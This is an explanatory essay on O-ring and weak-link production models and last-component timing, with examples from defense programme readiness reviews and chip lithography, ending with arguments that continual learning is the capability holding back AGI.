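# O-ring and weak-link models, and whether one lagging capability could set the date of AGI

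## How O-ring and weak-link models work

O-ring and weak-link models are economic models of production in which one bad part can spoil or limit the whole. O-rings were rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 NASA launched the shuttle in weather too cold for them, they failed, and Challenger exploded, killing its crew of seven. Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) opens with the accident because the malfunction of one component out of thousands was enough to cause it. The paper also gives two everyday examples: clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company can fail through bad marketing even if its design, manufacturing and accounting are excellent.

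The idea behind these models predates their name. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, trace it to work from the 1930s and 1950s on how industries supply one another, and they find the same mechanism in a 1957 paper by the physicist William Shockley on the productivity of researchers. Development economists used it to explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. More recently, economists have applied it to artificial intelligence, mostly to ask how much an economy gains when machines do some of its tasks and people still do the rest. A further question, outside the scope of Kremer's paper, is whether general intelligence is itself a product of this kind, made of many capabilities, so that the slowest to develop would determine when it arrives. The answer depends a good deal on which weak-link model one uses, since the models differ more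 than their shared name suggests.

### Kremer's production function

Kremer imagines a firm whose product takes several tasks to make, with one worker on each. Its expected output is

E(y) = k^α · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) · nB

Here E(y) is expected output, n is the number of tasks, and qᵢ is the quality of the worker on task i, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capital, meaning machines and buildings, is k, and the exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to it. B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task is done perfectly, so nB is what a flawless team of n would make with that capital. The key feature is that the qualities in the bracket are multiplied together.

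In the model, a worker's quality, q, is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker does their task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 per cent of the time and ruins the product the other 5 per cent, one who always reduces its value by 5 per cent, or one who does the task perfectly half the time and otherwise reduces its value by 10 per cent. The formula treats them alike because the firm in the model considers only the average.

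If ten tasks are each done at a skill level of 0.99, the product keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, of its full value. At 0.95, it keeps about 60 per cent. A four-point drop in each worker's skill therefore lowers output by thirty points, and adding more tasks would at first widen the gap. Kremer shows that in equilibrium wages rise with skill to the power n/(1 − α). With ten tasks and α at the conventional value of one third, that power is 15, so a worker who is one per cent more skilled, with colleagues who are also one per cent more skilled, earns about 16 per cent more. Kremer offered this as a possible explanation for enormous income gaps between countries whose workers do not differ enormously in skill.

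The multiplication depends on Kremer's assumption that different workers' mistakes are independent. If mistakes clustered instead, so that one car had both faulty brakes and faulty steering and the next had neither, the firm would lose less from the same number of mistakes, because a second mistake does no further damage to a car that is already worthless.

He also considered what happens when all the workers in an economy become half as good at two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 per cent, and so does the return to being better at any other task, which gives people who do those other tasks less reason to train. A bottleneck in this model therefore lowers both output and the value of improvements elsewhere.

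In the model, a firm also cannot make up for low skill by hiring more people. It can copy its entire production line as often as it likes, but within one line it cannot replace one good chef, copywriter or quarterback with two mediocre ones. Kremer states this as an assumption, and much of the model depends on it.

### Why good workers end up together

The best-known result in the paper concerns who works with whom. Take the formula and ask how much output rises when the worker on task 1 gets slightly better. The derivative is

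∂y/∂q₁ = k^α · nB · (q₂ × … × qₙ)

so the value of improving one worker is proportional to the quality of all the others. Differentiate again, this time with respect to that product of the others' qualities, and the result is k^α · nB, which is positive. Economists call this a positive cross-derivative. In plain words, a good colleague is worth more to a team that is already good, because the team is less likely to waste her work.

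Suppose two workshops each have two tasks, and of the four available workers, two have quality 0.9 and two have quality 0.5. If each workshop takes one good and one poor worker, each produces 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of its maximum, for a total of 0.90. If one workshop takes both good workers and the other takes both poor ones, they produce 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06. When qualities multiply, sorting workers by skill always produces more, by the square of the difference in skill (here 0.4², or 0.16). Firms with good workers can therefore outbid the others for more good workers, and the market sorts people by skill without anyone planning it.

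Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, which Kremer offers as a sign of such sorting. He also lists other patterns that fit the model, such as the larger size of firms in rich countries. He rightly cautions that each pattern could have other causes, and that they suggest production functions of this type matter in practice only when taken together. Fitting these broad facts is much weaker evidence for the model than measuring a particular production process would be.

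Another result, which gets less attention, is that better workers take on harder products. Kremer lets firms choose n. A product with more tasks is worth more if all goes well, with diminishing gains, but it also offers more places to go wrong. The best number of tasks satisfies

−log(q) = B′(n)/B(n)

where B(n) is now the value of output per task when all goes well and B′(n) is the rate at which that value grows as tasks are added. A higher q makes the left side smaller, so n has to rise until the right side has shrunk to match. Suppose, purely for illustration, that B(n) grows with the square root of n. Firms whose workers have quality 0.95 then do best with about ten tasks, and firms with workers at 0.99 do best with about fifty. Both end up delivering some 60 per cent of what perfect work would give. (The tie is an artefact of the square root.) The better firm has used up its extra reliability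 on a more complicated product, which is Kremer's account of why rich countries make aircraft and poor ones make textiles. It also means that a measured failure rate, taken alone, says little about skill unless one knows how hard the work was.

The order of the tasks also matters if workers can spot a ruined item and stop spending effort on it. In this variant of the model, Kremer finds that the best workers should do the last tasks, because a late mistake destroys more accumulated work than an early one. His example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable.

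### From the product to the minimum

Jack Hirshleifer described an earlier and stricter rule than Kremer's in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), a paper on public goods, which everyone in a community enjoys once anyone provides them. Economists had usually assumed that the community gets the sum of what its members put in. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, it gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. At the other extreme is his best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts, as when there is one prize and any member's effort might win it.

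Under the weakest-link rule, or minimum rule, the whole is exactly as good as its worst part, so improving any other part adds nothing until the worst part improves. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the earlier paper of the same title, described a range of rules between the sum and the minimum. Contributions are ranked from smallest to largest, and each is given a weight. If every weight is 1, the result is the ordinary sum, and if the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have 0, it is the minimum. Weights that shrink gradually from the smallest contribution to the largest give the rules in between. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) later treated these milder "weaker-link" cases as the general situation, with Hirshleifer's original weakest-link rule as an extreme.

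Economists who study production usually cover the same middle ground with a different tool, the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number for how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. When σ is very large, inputs are interchangeable. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and weak links bind. Charles Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, whose journal version followed in 2011, used this function to turn Kremer's insight into something with an adjustable dial. For n parts with qualities x₁ to xₙ, it reads

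M = [(x₁^η + … + xₙ^η)/n]^(1/η), with σ = 1/(1 − η)

Statisticians call this the power mean. At η = 1 it is the arithmetic average, and as η approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product. At η = −1 (σ = 0.5) it is the harmonic mean. As η approaches minus infinity, σ falls to zero and M becomes the minimum. The lower η is, the more weight the worst parts get. Jones thinks η below zero is plausible for the inputs firms buy from one another, because it is hard to use transport in place of electricity.

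An example with ten parts, nine at 1 and one at 0.1, shows how much the choice of rule matters. The last two columns of the table cover two other cases, one in which all ten parts are slightly flawed and one in which nine parts improve without limit while the tenth stays at 0.1.

| Rule | σ | Nine parts at 1, one at 0.1 | All ten parts at 0.95 | Ceiling when nine parts improve without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
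| Arithmetic mean | infinite | 0.91 | 0.95 | none |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.79 | 0.95 | none |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Kremer's product | (see text) | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.1, since no part can exceed 1 |

An object with nine parts at 1 and one at 0.1 is 91 per cent complete under the arithmetic mean but 10 per cent complete under the minimum rule. The choice of rule also determines which improvements matter most. Under the harmonic mean, a one per cent improvement in the weak part raises the score ten times as much as the same improvement in any other part. Under the minimum rule, only an improvement in the weak part raises it. Doubling the weak part to 0.2 raises the arithmetic mean only from 0.91 to 0.92, but it raises the harmonic mean from 0.53 to 0.71.

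The product and the minimum give the same output in the first case but differ in others. Ten parts at 0.95 include no real weak link, so the minimum rule gives 0.95, but Kremer's product gives 0.60 because small flaws compound. Output under the O-ring function therefore depends on the number of parts as well as the quality of the worst one. The O-ring function is milder than the minimum in one respect, because a one per cent improvement in any part raises output by one per cent, whereas under the minimum only improving the worst part can raise output.

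In Kremer's model, a single bad part lowers the product so much because quality is a share of maximum value and so cannot exceed 1. Without that cap, nine parts at about 1.29 would fully make up for one part at 0.1, since 1.29 to the ninth power is close to ten. Much of the later disagreement about AI is over whether "human level" on a capability is a cap of this kind or only a mark on a longer scale, and economics cannot settle that. If abilities far beyond human level count for extra, they can make up for a bad part under both the product and the geometric mean. Under the harmonic mean they can do so only up to a point, since nine infinitely good parts and one at 0.1 give exactly 1.

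### Can the whole be worse than its worst part?

In some descriptions of weak-link models, total output cannot exceed the output of the weakest link, but the harmonic mean in the table is 0.53 with a worst part of 0.1. Both are right, because the harmonic mean divides the sum over parts by the number of parts, n, and those descriptions do not. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the CES function to study automation and growth, and illustrates it with a sum over tasks that is not divided by n. In that version, if every task but one has infinite output, total output equals the output of the remaining task. If the other tasks have finite output, the total is lower.

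The parts are like ten equal stages of a job that one person does in turn, each at its own speed. If every stage runs at speed 1, the job takes 10 hours. If one stage slows to 0.1, the job takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours. The average speed is then 10/19, or 0.53, which is the harmonic mean of the ten speeds. The worker finishes 1/19 of a job per hour, or 0.053, which is the unnormalised CES sum at σ = 0.5. This is below 0.1, the speed of the slowest stage, as Jones and Tonetti say it must be. But a worker with every stage at speed 1 finishes only 0.1 jobs per hour, and 0.053 is 53 per cent of that rate.

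Of the CES forms, only the undivided sum keeps output below the weakest link, partly because the total is in different units from the average. Jones and Tonetti note in a footnote that this strict bound requires a countable list of separate tasks and fails for the smooth continuum of tasks in their full model. Kremer's product also never exceeds its worst part, because multiplying by numbers no greater than 1 cannot raise the result. A power mean, in contrast, is always at or above its worst part. So σ below 1 does not by itself imply that the whole cannot be better than its worst capability.

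### Complements across tasks, substitutes within them

All these rules say how finished tasks combine. They leave open how each task gets done, and there the weak link often has a way out. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, the output of task i is

Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ

where K is capital, L is labour, and each ψ says how productive that factor is at this task. The plus sign is the important thing. Between tasks, machines and people are stuck with one another's output, because every task is essential. Inside a task, a machine can do the whole of it in place of a person, and a firm will use whichever is cheaper. Their example from farming is tilling the soil, which people did first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The task stayed essential throughout and the method changed completely. Tasks are complements across the process, and methods are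 substitutes within each task.

Kremer noted this exception to his rule. When a second pilot is in the cockpit as a backup, the two pilots' chances of success do not multiply. If those chances are a and b, the plane is safe with probability a + b − ab. The cross-derivative is negative, so the better one pilot is, the less a good second pilot adds. This reverses the sorting result, and Kremer concludes that it is best to match the highest skill with the lowest. With four pilots at 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, two mixed crews are each safe 95 per cent of the time, for an expected 1.90 safe flights, while sorted crews are safe 99 and 75 per cent of the time, for 1.74.

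Backups also help in the ten-part example. If the weak part works one time in ten, a second independent attempt raises its quality from 0.1 to 0.19, ten attempts raise it to 0.65, and twenty-two raise it to 0.9. This is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, applied inside one task. It depends on two conditions that are easy to assume but often missing. Someone must be able to recognise the good attempt, and the attempts must fail for unrelated reasons, unlike spare O-rings of the same rubber, which would have been exposed to the same cold.

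Moving more resources to a weak link can also raise output, even when nobody finds a new method. Jones compares an economy that spreads capital and labour evenly over its industries with one whose markets allocate them. Suppose that a factory needs equal amounts from ten industries, under the strict minimum rule, and that a worker makes one unit in nine of them but only 0.1 in the tenth. With one worker in each industry, the factory's output is 0.1. If workers move until every industry's output is equal, the weak industry takes a little over five of the ten, and each industry makes 0.53 of a unit. Output now depends on the harmonic mean of the industries' productivities instead of the minimum, which is the change that Jones derives for his general model. Although his paper sets out to show that weak links matter, he concludes that complementarity often has smaller effects than one might expect,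 because substitution works against it.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which changes the value of automating the next one.

Whether something is a weak link can depend on how it is used. Jones observes that computers are now nearly essential to banking and to designing computer chips, but for an evening's entertainment people can play a computer game, watch television or go for a bicycle ride. Hidalgo and Stojkoski include the degree of need in their formula. In the simplest case, a capability contributes the factor 1 − d(1 − r), where r is how far the economy has the capability and d is how intensely the activity requires it. If r is 0.1 and the activity fully needs the capability (d = 1),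 the factor is 0.1, and the weak link limits output as much as it does in Kremer's model. With the same r, the factor rises to 0.55 at d = 0.5 and to 0.91 at d = 0.1, where the weakness hardly matters.

It is also not always clear what counts as a part. Kremer remarks that one can describe a waiter as doing a single task with quality 0.97, or as doing three (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the bill) at about 0.99 each. The product is the same either way, since 0.99³ is about 0.97, but an average can change a lot. Splitting the bad part of the ten-part example into two parts at 0.1 each lowers the arithmetic mean from 0.91 to 0.84, even though the work is the same. The minimum stays at 0.1. This is a problem for averaging over capabilities, because there is no agreed way to divide cognitive work into parts.

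### The terms from AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at human level across cognitive work, but definitions differ on how much of that work must be at human level. Some require every kind, which amounts to the minimum rule. Others require most kinds, or a human-level average, as in scores that add up separate capabilities. Suppose human level is 1, and a system scores 1 on nine of ten capabilities and 0.1 on the last. It is AGI if most capabilities must reach human level, 91 per cent of the way there on a plain average, and only 10 per cent of the way there under the minimum rule.

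The weights are the numbers inside a trained model that hold what it has learned. During training, the developer's software adjusts them in many small steps, each of which makes the model's output slightly better by some measure. The developer normally fixes the weights when training ends, and in today's deployed models they don't change with use.

In-context learning is when a model adapts to information in its current input without any change to its weights. For example, if a user shows a model a few invoices sorted by her firm's private codes, it may pick up the scheme and sort the next one correctly. If she starts again with an empty input, the model will no longer have the scheme.

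In continual learning, a system makes lasting improvements from experience after deployment without losing what it knew before. Keeping that earlier knowledge is part of what makes this hard, because neural networks tend to get worse at things they could already do when developers train them further on new material alone.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory files and instructions. For example, it can have the model write notes at the end of a working session, save them as files and add them to the model's input the next day. The model's weights stay fixed, but the system carries information from one day to the next.

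People who expect a single capability to hold up AGI usually name continual learning, and weak-link models help explain why. An employee who is no better after six months than on the first morning is a poor employee, however clever, and a model with fixed weights seems to be in the same position. Nearly every kind of work that lasts longer than an afternoon involves learning on the job, so a failure there would lower the quality of many tasks at once. In Hidalgo and Stojkoski's terms, learning on the job would have a high d almost everywhere. One objection is that lasting changes to the weights are only one way to improve with experience, and that a model can also use a long input or a harness full of notes. If these are good substitutes, the weak part of the ten-part example is no longer at 0.1.

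## When a technology is ready only if its last component is

If one part of a product is missing altogether, output is zero under the minimum rule, under Kremer's product, and under the geometric and harmonic means. Only the arithmetic mean still gives credit for the other parts. So when each component of a technology is either ready or not, nearly all the weak-link rules agree about timing. The technology arrives on the date of its last component:

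T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Here Tᵢ is the date component i becomes ready, and T is the date the whole technology does. This last-component rule is the minimum rule stated in terms of dates. It gives dates much later than those for the components taken individually.

### The expected wait

Suppose that a technology needs n components and that work on all of them starts today. Each has the same small chance of arriving in any month, however long people have already waited for it, so its wait is what statisticians call exponential. The average wait for each component is m years, and the waits are independent, so knowing when one component arrives doesn't help predict when the others will.

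While all n components are outstanding, any of them could come next, and the first arrives after m/n years on average. Then n − 1 are left, and the next takes m/(n − 1) years. This goes on until only one is left, which takes m years by itself. The expected wait for the whole technology is the sum of these steps:

E(T) = m(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

With five components and a ten-year mean, the sum is about 23 years. The first four components take about 13 of those years and the fifth takes another ten, so a project with four of its five components finished is, on average, only a little over halfway through. Adding components lengthens the wait slowly, with ten taking 29 years and a hundred taking 52.

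The chance that the technology is ready by a given date is the product of the chances for its components, which is Kremer's multiplication applied to probabilities. After ten years each component has a 63 per cent chance of having arrived, but the chance that all five have is 10 per cent. A forecaster can therefore think that each component will probably be ready within a decade and still have to conclude that the whole technology is very unlikely to be.

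Much of this delay comes from assuming exponential waits, which vary widely. If each component were equally likely to arrive at any time between year 5 and year 15, the mean wait would still be ten years, but all five components would take about 13 years on average instead of 23. If each took exactly ten years, so would the whole. The more uncertain people are about when each component will arrive, the more delay the last-component rule adds.

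If the components differ, so that four have a mean wait of five years and one has a mean wait of thirty, the expected wait for all five is 32 years, only two years longer than for the slow one alone. Doubling the speed of all four quick components would shorten the expected wait by about a year and a half, while doubling the speed of the slow one would shorten it by more than 13 years. Yet there is a 28 per cent chance that the slow component is not the last to arrive, because a wait that is long on average can turn out short.

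### Technology readiness levels

Engineers rarely know such averages, but they can rate how far each component has come, usually on the technology readiness level (TRL) scale, which NASA developed and the US armed forces adopted. It runs from 1 to 9. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principle. At level 4, the basic parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they work in a simulated setting. Level 6 requires a prototype that works in a relevant environment, such as a very realistic laboratory, and level 7 requires one that works in an operational environment, such as a test aircraft. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked on real missions.

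A weapon usually depends on several critical technologies, and assessors commonly judge it by the least mature of them. In its yearly reviews of the Pentagon's largest programmes, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) counts a programme's technologies as mature only if every critical one has reached level 7. For satellites it accepts level 6, because demonstrations in space are hard to arrange. In GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), the Airborne Laser, a converted Boeing 747 meant to shoot down missiles, had one mature critical technology and six that the programme office rated as nearly mature. The programme as a whole therefore did not meet GAO's standard.

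GAO also examined whether development costs grew more in programmes that began full development before all their critical technologies were mature. It compared each programme's latest estimate of development cost with its first full estimate. A year later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) repeated the comparison on 62 systems, up from 52, and also compared delays.

| Growth since the first full estimate | All critical technologies mature at the start | Some immature at the start |
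|---|---|---|
| Development cost, 2006 review | 4.8% | 34.9% |
| Development cost, 2007 review | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Development cost, 2007, each programme counted equally | 7% | 56% |
| Cost per weapon, 2007 review | under 1% | 30% |
| Cost per weapon, 2007, each programme counted equally | 21% | 31% |
| Schedule, 2007 review | under 1 month | over 20 months |

Except where noted in the table, the cost figures give expensive programmes more weight. Counting every programme equally widens the gap in development cost in the 2007 review from about 30 points to 49, and shrinks the gap in cost per weapon from about 30 points to 10.

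The mature group was also very small. In the 2006 review, only three of the 30 programmes with data on this point (10 per cent) had started with mature technologies, and in 2007 the share was 16 per cent. GAO relied on the programme offices to rate their own technologies and in most cases did not check the ratings. Programmes that start with proven technology may also be attempting less. An upgrade to an existing radar is likely to exceed its budget by less than a new kind of aircraft, regardless of how mature the parts are at the start.

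Programmes that met the Pentagon's own readiness standard, which was one level lower than GAO's, had cost growth of 18.8 per cent in the 2006 review and 8.4 per cent in the 2007 review. Both figures lie between those for GAO's mature and immature groups, so cost growth fell as the required readiness rose. This makes the link between immaturity and cost more believable, though differences in the programmes' ambition could produce the same pattern.

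The comparison does not test the last-component rule, because GAO put a programme with one immature technology in the same group as a programme with six. The figures can't show whether the single worst part decides the outcome or whether problems increase with the number of weak parts. They do suggest that a programme with any immature part is unlikely to finish on time.

Overruns also tend to emerge late. GAO traced 29 programmes that had finished development or gone into production, and found that their development costs had grown by 28 per cent in all. Only 8.5 percentage points of that growth came before the main design review, which on average fell roughly halfway through development. A programme that seems on schedule at that point may not have reached the hard part yet.

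### Parts that work alone but not together

The lowest readiness level among a system's technologies does not account for how well they fit together. The Army's Aerial Common Sensor, a reconnaissance aircraft, entered development in July 2004 with one of its six critical technologies mature and two more close to it. Five months later, the contractor told the Army that the equipment would be too heavy for the chosen aircraft. Raising any one of the six technologies to level 9 would not have increased the weight the aircraft could carry. The Army ended the development contract in January 2006. According to GAO, a review team blamed, among other things, too little study of integration while the technologies were still in development. A milder integration problem delayed the Airborne Laser, whose main flight test slipped to late 2008 because of difficulty joining the laser to the equipment that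 aims it.

Brian Sauser and colleagues proposed a "system readiness level" in 2006 to fill this gap. It rates the connection between each pair of technologies on an integration scale and combines those ratings with the TRLs. The matrix form of the calculation first divides every rating by 9 to put it between 0 and 1. For each technology, it then multiplies the rating of every connected technology by the rating of the connection and averages the results, counting the technology as connected to itself. The system's score is the average of these technology scores.

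If two technologies are both at level 9 but the connection between them is at level 3, the lowest TRL is 9, which implies that the system is finished. The system readiness score is (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67, which correctly indicates that work remains.

But the score is an average, so it can hide a weak link. Three technologies with perfect connections, two at level 9 and one at level 1 (little more than an observed principle), score 0.70, which is higher than the pair whose only problem was the connection. Readiness levels are also ranks, and nothing in their definitions makes level 6 twice as ready as level 3. Taking a minimum requires only that the levels be in the right order, while multiplying and averaging require much more. A simpler fix would be to rate the connections and take the minimum over technologies and connections together.

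Integration also affects dates more directly, because engineers can't test the complete system until the last component exists. If the final tests take two years, they add two years to T.

### The component and what surrounds it

Some of the things a technology needs are outside the product. In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) separated problems inside a product from problems around it, using the example of machines that print circuits on computer chips. Such a machine shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. Adner and Kapoor call the light source and lens components because the toolmaker builds them into the machine. They call the mask and resist complements because the chipmaker has to add them. For an electric car, the battery is a component and the charging station is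 a complement.

Adner and Kapoor studied all ten generations of lithography machines introduced between 1972 and 2009. Each new generation could print finer detail than the leading one from the day it went on sale, and chipmakers wanted finer detail throughout, so they had a reason to switch quickly. Adner and Kapoor measured how many years each generation took to overtake the old leader in annual market share. They interviewed 32 industry experts and rated the difficulty of the complements, masks and resists, by counting articles about problems with them in the main trade journal. They also measured how much the old machines kept improving after the new one appeared.

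| | Old machines improved little | Old machines improved a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Mask and resist needed little new work | Contact to proximity, 2 years; proximity to projection, 2; projection to G-line, 5; DUV 193 to DUV 193 immersion, 4 | G-line to I-line, 7 years |
| Mask and resist needed major new work | Projection to E-beam, never; projection to X-ray, never | I-line to DUV 248, 11 years; DUV 248 to DUV 193, 11; DUV 193 to DUV 157, never |

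DUV stands for deep ultraviolet, and the numbers are wavelengths in nanometres. Every generation that could reuse the existing masks and resists overtook the leader within seven years. Of the five generations that needed new ones, two took at least eleven years and three never overtook the leader.

The DUV 248 machine went on sale in 1988, but the resists of the time could not absorb enough energy at its wavelength to react properly. For about six years, chipmakers could buy a superior machine but had no good resist to use with it, while chemists developed a new kind, the chemically amplified resist. Papers on the problem at the industry's annual conference began in 1984 and peaked in 1994, and sales of the machine took off as the number of papers fell.

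In the table's cases, improvements in the old technology matter too. While the new resist was being developed, a better kind of mask lowered the limit of I-line machines from 500 nanometres to 350, so DUV 248 had to compete with better machines. I-line itself needed no major new complements, but it still took seven years to overtake its predecessor because makers kept enlarging the older machines' lenses. The last-component rule can therefore date when a technology works, but not when people switch to it.

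The evidence is only ten cases from one industry, and the measures are rough. Adner and Kapoor split the generations into high and low difficulty at the average number of articles, 4.6, but a troubled generation may attract more articles because it is late. They guarded against this in part by leaving out articles that appeared more than five years after launch, and the experts they interviewed agreed with the ratings. One of their predictions failed. E-beam and X-ray machines should have taken off once their problems were solved, but other machines overtook them first.

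Adner and Kapoor found in *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (2010) that hard problems in a new technology's components increase the advantage of the first firms to adopt it, while hard problems in its complements reduce that advantage. A likely reason is that rivals must solve the component problems too, whereas an early adopter can't sell much until someone else solves the complement problems, which gives rivals time to catch up.

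In the 2016 paper, Adner and Kapoor use the last-component rule mainly to rule out dates. They argue that it hardly matters whether a hydrogen car's fuel cell needs four more years or eight, because the network to supply hydrogen will take decades. They claim only that the whole system will not be ready soon, not that they know when it will be. This is a sensible use of the rule, because a solid estimate for one slow component is enough to set the earliest date for the whole system, while a central estimate needs the dates of every component.

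### Bottlenecks attract effort

The arithmetic so far treats each component's average wait as fixed, but people can see which part is late and move to work on it. The historian Thomas Hughes described this in *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply, using the military term "reverse salient" for a section of an advancing battle line that has fallen behind. In Hughes's account, technical systems also advance unevenly, and engineers find the lagging part, turn it into well-defined problems and concentrate on those.

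The economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why inventors choose one problem over another. He argued that an imbalance between parts guides the choice because people can see where a gain is going to waste, whereas the wish to cut costs can't explain it because it applies to every cost at once. In many cases in his history of American machine tools, which Adner and Kapoor draw on, users could not benefit from a better machine until somebody improved the drills and cutting materials that went with it. The machine could also be the part that lagged. When high-speed steel appeared around 1900, cutting tools could work faster than the machines that held them could stand, and makers had to redesign the machines.

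In the earlier example, four components arrive quickly and the fifth takes thirty years on average. If the people who built the first four then move to the fifth and triple its yearly chance of arriving, the expected wait for all five falls from 32 years to under 18. Much of the optimism about continual learning depends on the effort now going into it producing a similar speedup.

The size of the multiplier depends on the problem, and extra effort helps most when people know what to try. The chip industry worked for years on DUV 157, which needed a new laser, much purer lens materials and new mask materials, and never got it to market on any scale. The industry did develop a resist for DUV 248, but the work peaked ten years after the first conference papers.

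### When the last component doesn't set the date

DUV 157 is also an example of how an industry can do without a component. Its components never became ready, but chipmakers got finer circuits another way. In 2005 toolmakers put a liquid between the lens and the wafer of the older DUV 193 machine. This gave finer detail at the same wavelength, so chipmakers could keep their light sources, lenses, masks and resists with fairly small improvements. These immersion machines overtook ordinary DUV 193 machines in four years.

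Hughes's larger example is Edison's early power stations. They supplied low-voltage direct current, which needed so much copper that the stations could serve only customers within a mile or so. Engineers reduced the amount of copper needed but could not remove the limit. A rival system, alternating current, solved the problem by using transformers to raise the voltage for long lines and lower it again for customers.

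A workaround is a second route to the same function, so the function is available as soon as either route is ready. If the component with a thirty-year mean has an independent alternative that is just as slow, the average wait for the first of them is 15 years, and the average wait for the whole technology falls from 32 years to about 18. A claim that a component is indispensable is therefore a claim about every possible substitute, which is much harder to support than a claim that the component itself is far off.

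A technology can also arrive without the missing part, in a weaker form, for buyers who don't much need that part. Electron-beam machines draw circuits directly on the wafer very precisely, but can take ten hours per wafer. They never displaced other machines in mass production. Mask makers, however, adopted them to draw masks, where precision matters most and one slow drawing can be used for many wafers. The last-component rule doesn't cover such cases because it treats a technology as either ready or not.

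GAO now recommends a version of the same approach. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered a five-year fast track between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. Army Times reports in *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) that many of these technologies were below level 6. (The 12 years in that headline are GAO's average time to deliver a first capability, not a delay.) GAO advises taking the immature technologies out, developing them separately, and delivering a first version with basic abilities that later versions can extend. This only helps if the basic version is worth having, as an aircraft may be without its newest sensor but is not without a working engine.

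Finally, components often don't arrive independently. Work on lenses for DUV 157 led to better lenses for DUV 193, and resists developed for shorter wavelengths improved the older resists. Suppose that half of each component's yearly chance of arriving comes from a single discovery that would supply all five, and the other half from work on that component alone. Each component still takes ten years on average, but the expected wait for all five falls from 23 years to under 17. If the components always arrived together, the expected wait would be ten years.

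A shared cause can also hold back several technologies at once. E-beam and X-ray machines first went on sale in the 1970s, but both lacked a suitable resist. DUV 248 had much the same problem more than a decade later.

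## The view that AGI will arrive when its slowest capability does

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) is the best-known person to apply something like the last-component rule to AGI. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that AGI was not close, because language models don't get better with practice as people do. He called their lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem".

His evidence was mostly his own experience. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to clean up transcripts, find passages worth posting and help him write essays. He rated the models about five out of ten at this work, which might be a fair start for a new assistant, but they did not improve as an assistant would.

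Patel argues that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements. A model can do some of this for an hour. When he writes an essay with one, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them its suggestions improve. That improvement is lost when the session ends.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by having a pupil try to play, sending her away at her first mistake, and writing down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no pupil will learn the saxophone this way. In August 2026, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* repeated the example with an endless queue of pupils who write the notes themselves, which is closer to how a harness with memory files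 works. Patel still thought that experience has to go "into the brain" at some point.

The example is most convincing for skills that are hard to put into words. Patel expects written summaries to be less brittle in software engineering, which is mostly text. Even there, he has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, undo an improvement because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. The comparison may also understate what the models can do, because his pupils are beginners, while a language model starts a job with considerable general skill. An experienced saxophonist who joins a new band can do a lot with written notes. So the argument depends on how much of learning a job is like learning the instrument rather than the band's repertoire.

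### Why not train every skill in advance?

Meanwhile, AI companies were teaching models particular skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments for web browsers and spreadsheets. He thinks this effort is a bad sign, because the practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and AGI is not near if they won't.

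Patel illustrates the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked what makes human workers valuable. It isn't worth building a training process for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A worker does a hundred things a day that need judgement and local knowledge, and those things change from day to day. Patel concludes that no fixed set of trained skills could automate even one job.

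One reply is that teaching a skill once, to every copy of a model, is more efficient than having each copy learn it at work. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. His inference from the AI companies' behaviour is weaker, because a company that expected continual learning in three years would still want something to sell in the meantime, and one that didn't know when to expect it would sensibly pursue both approaches.

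### Slow adoption by firms

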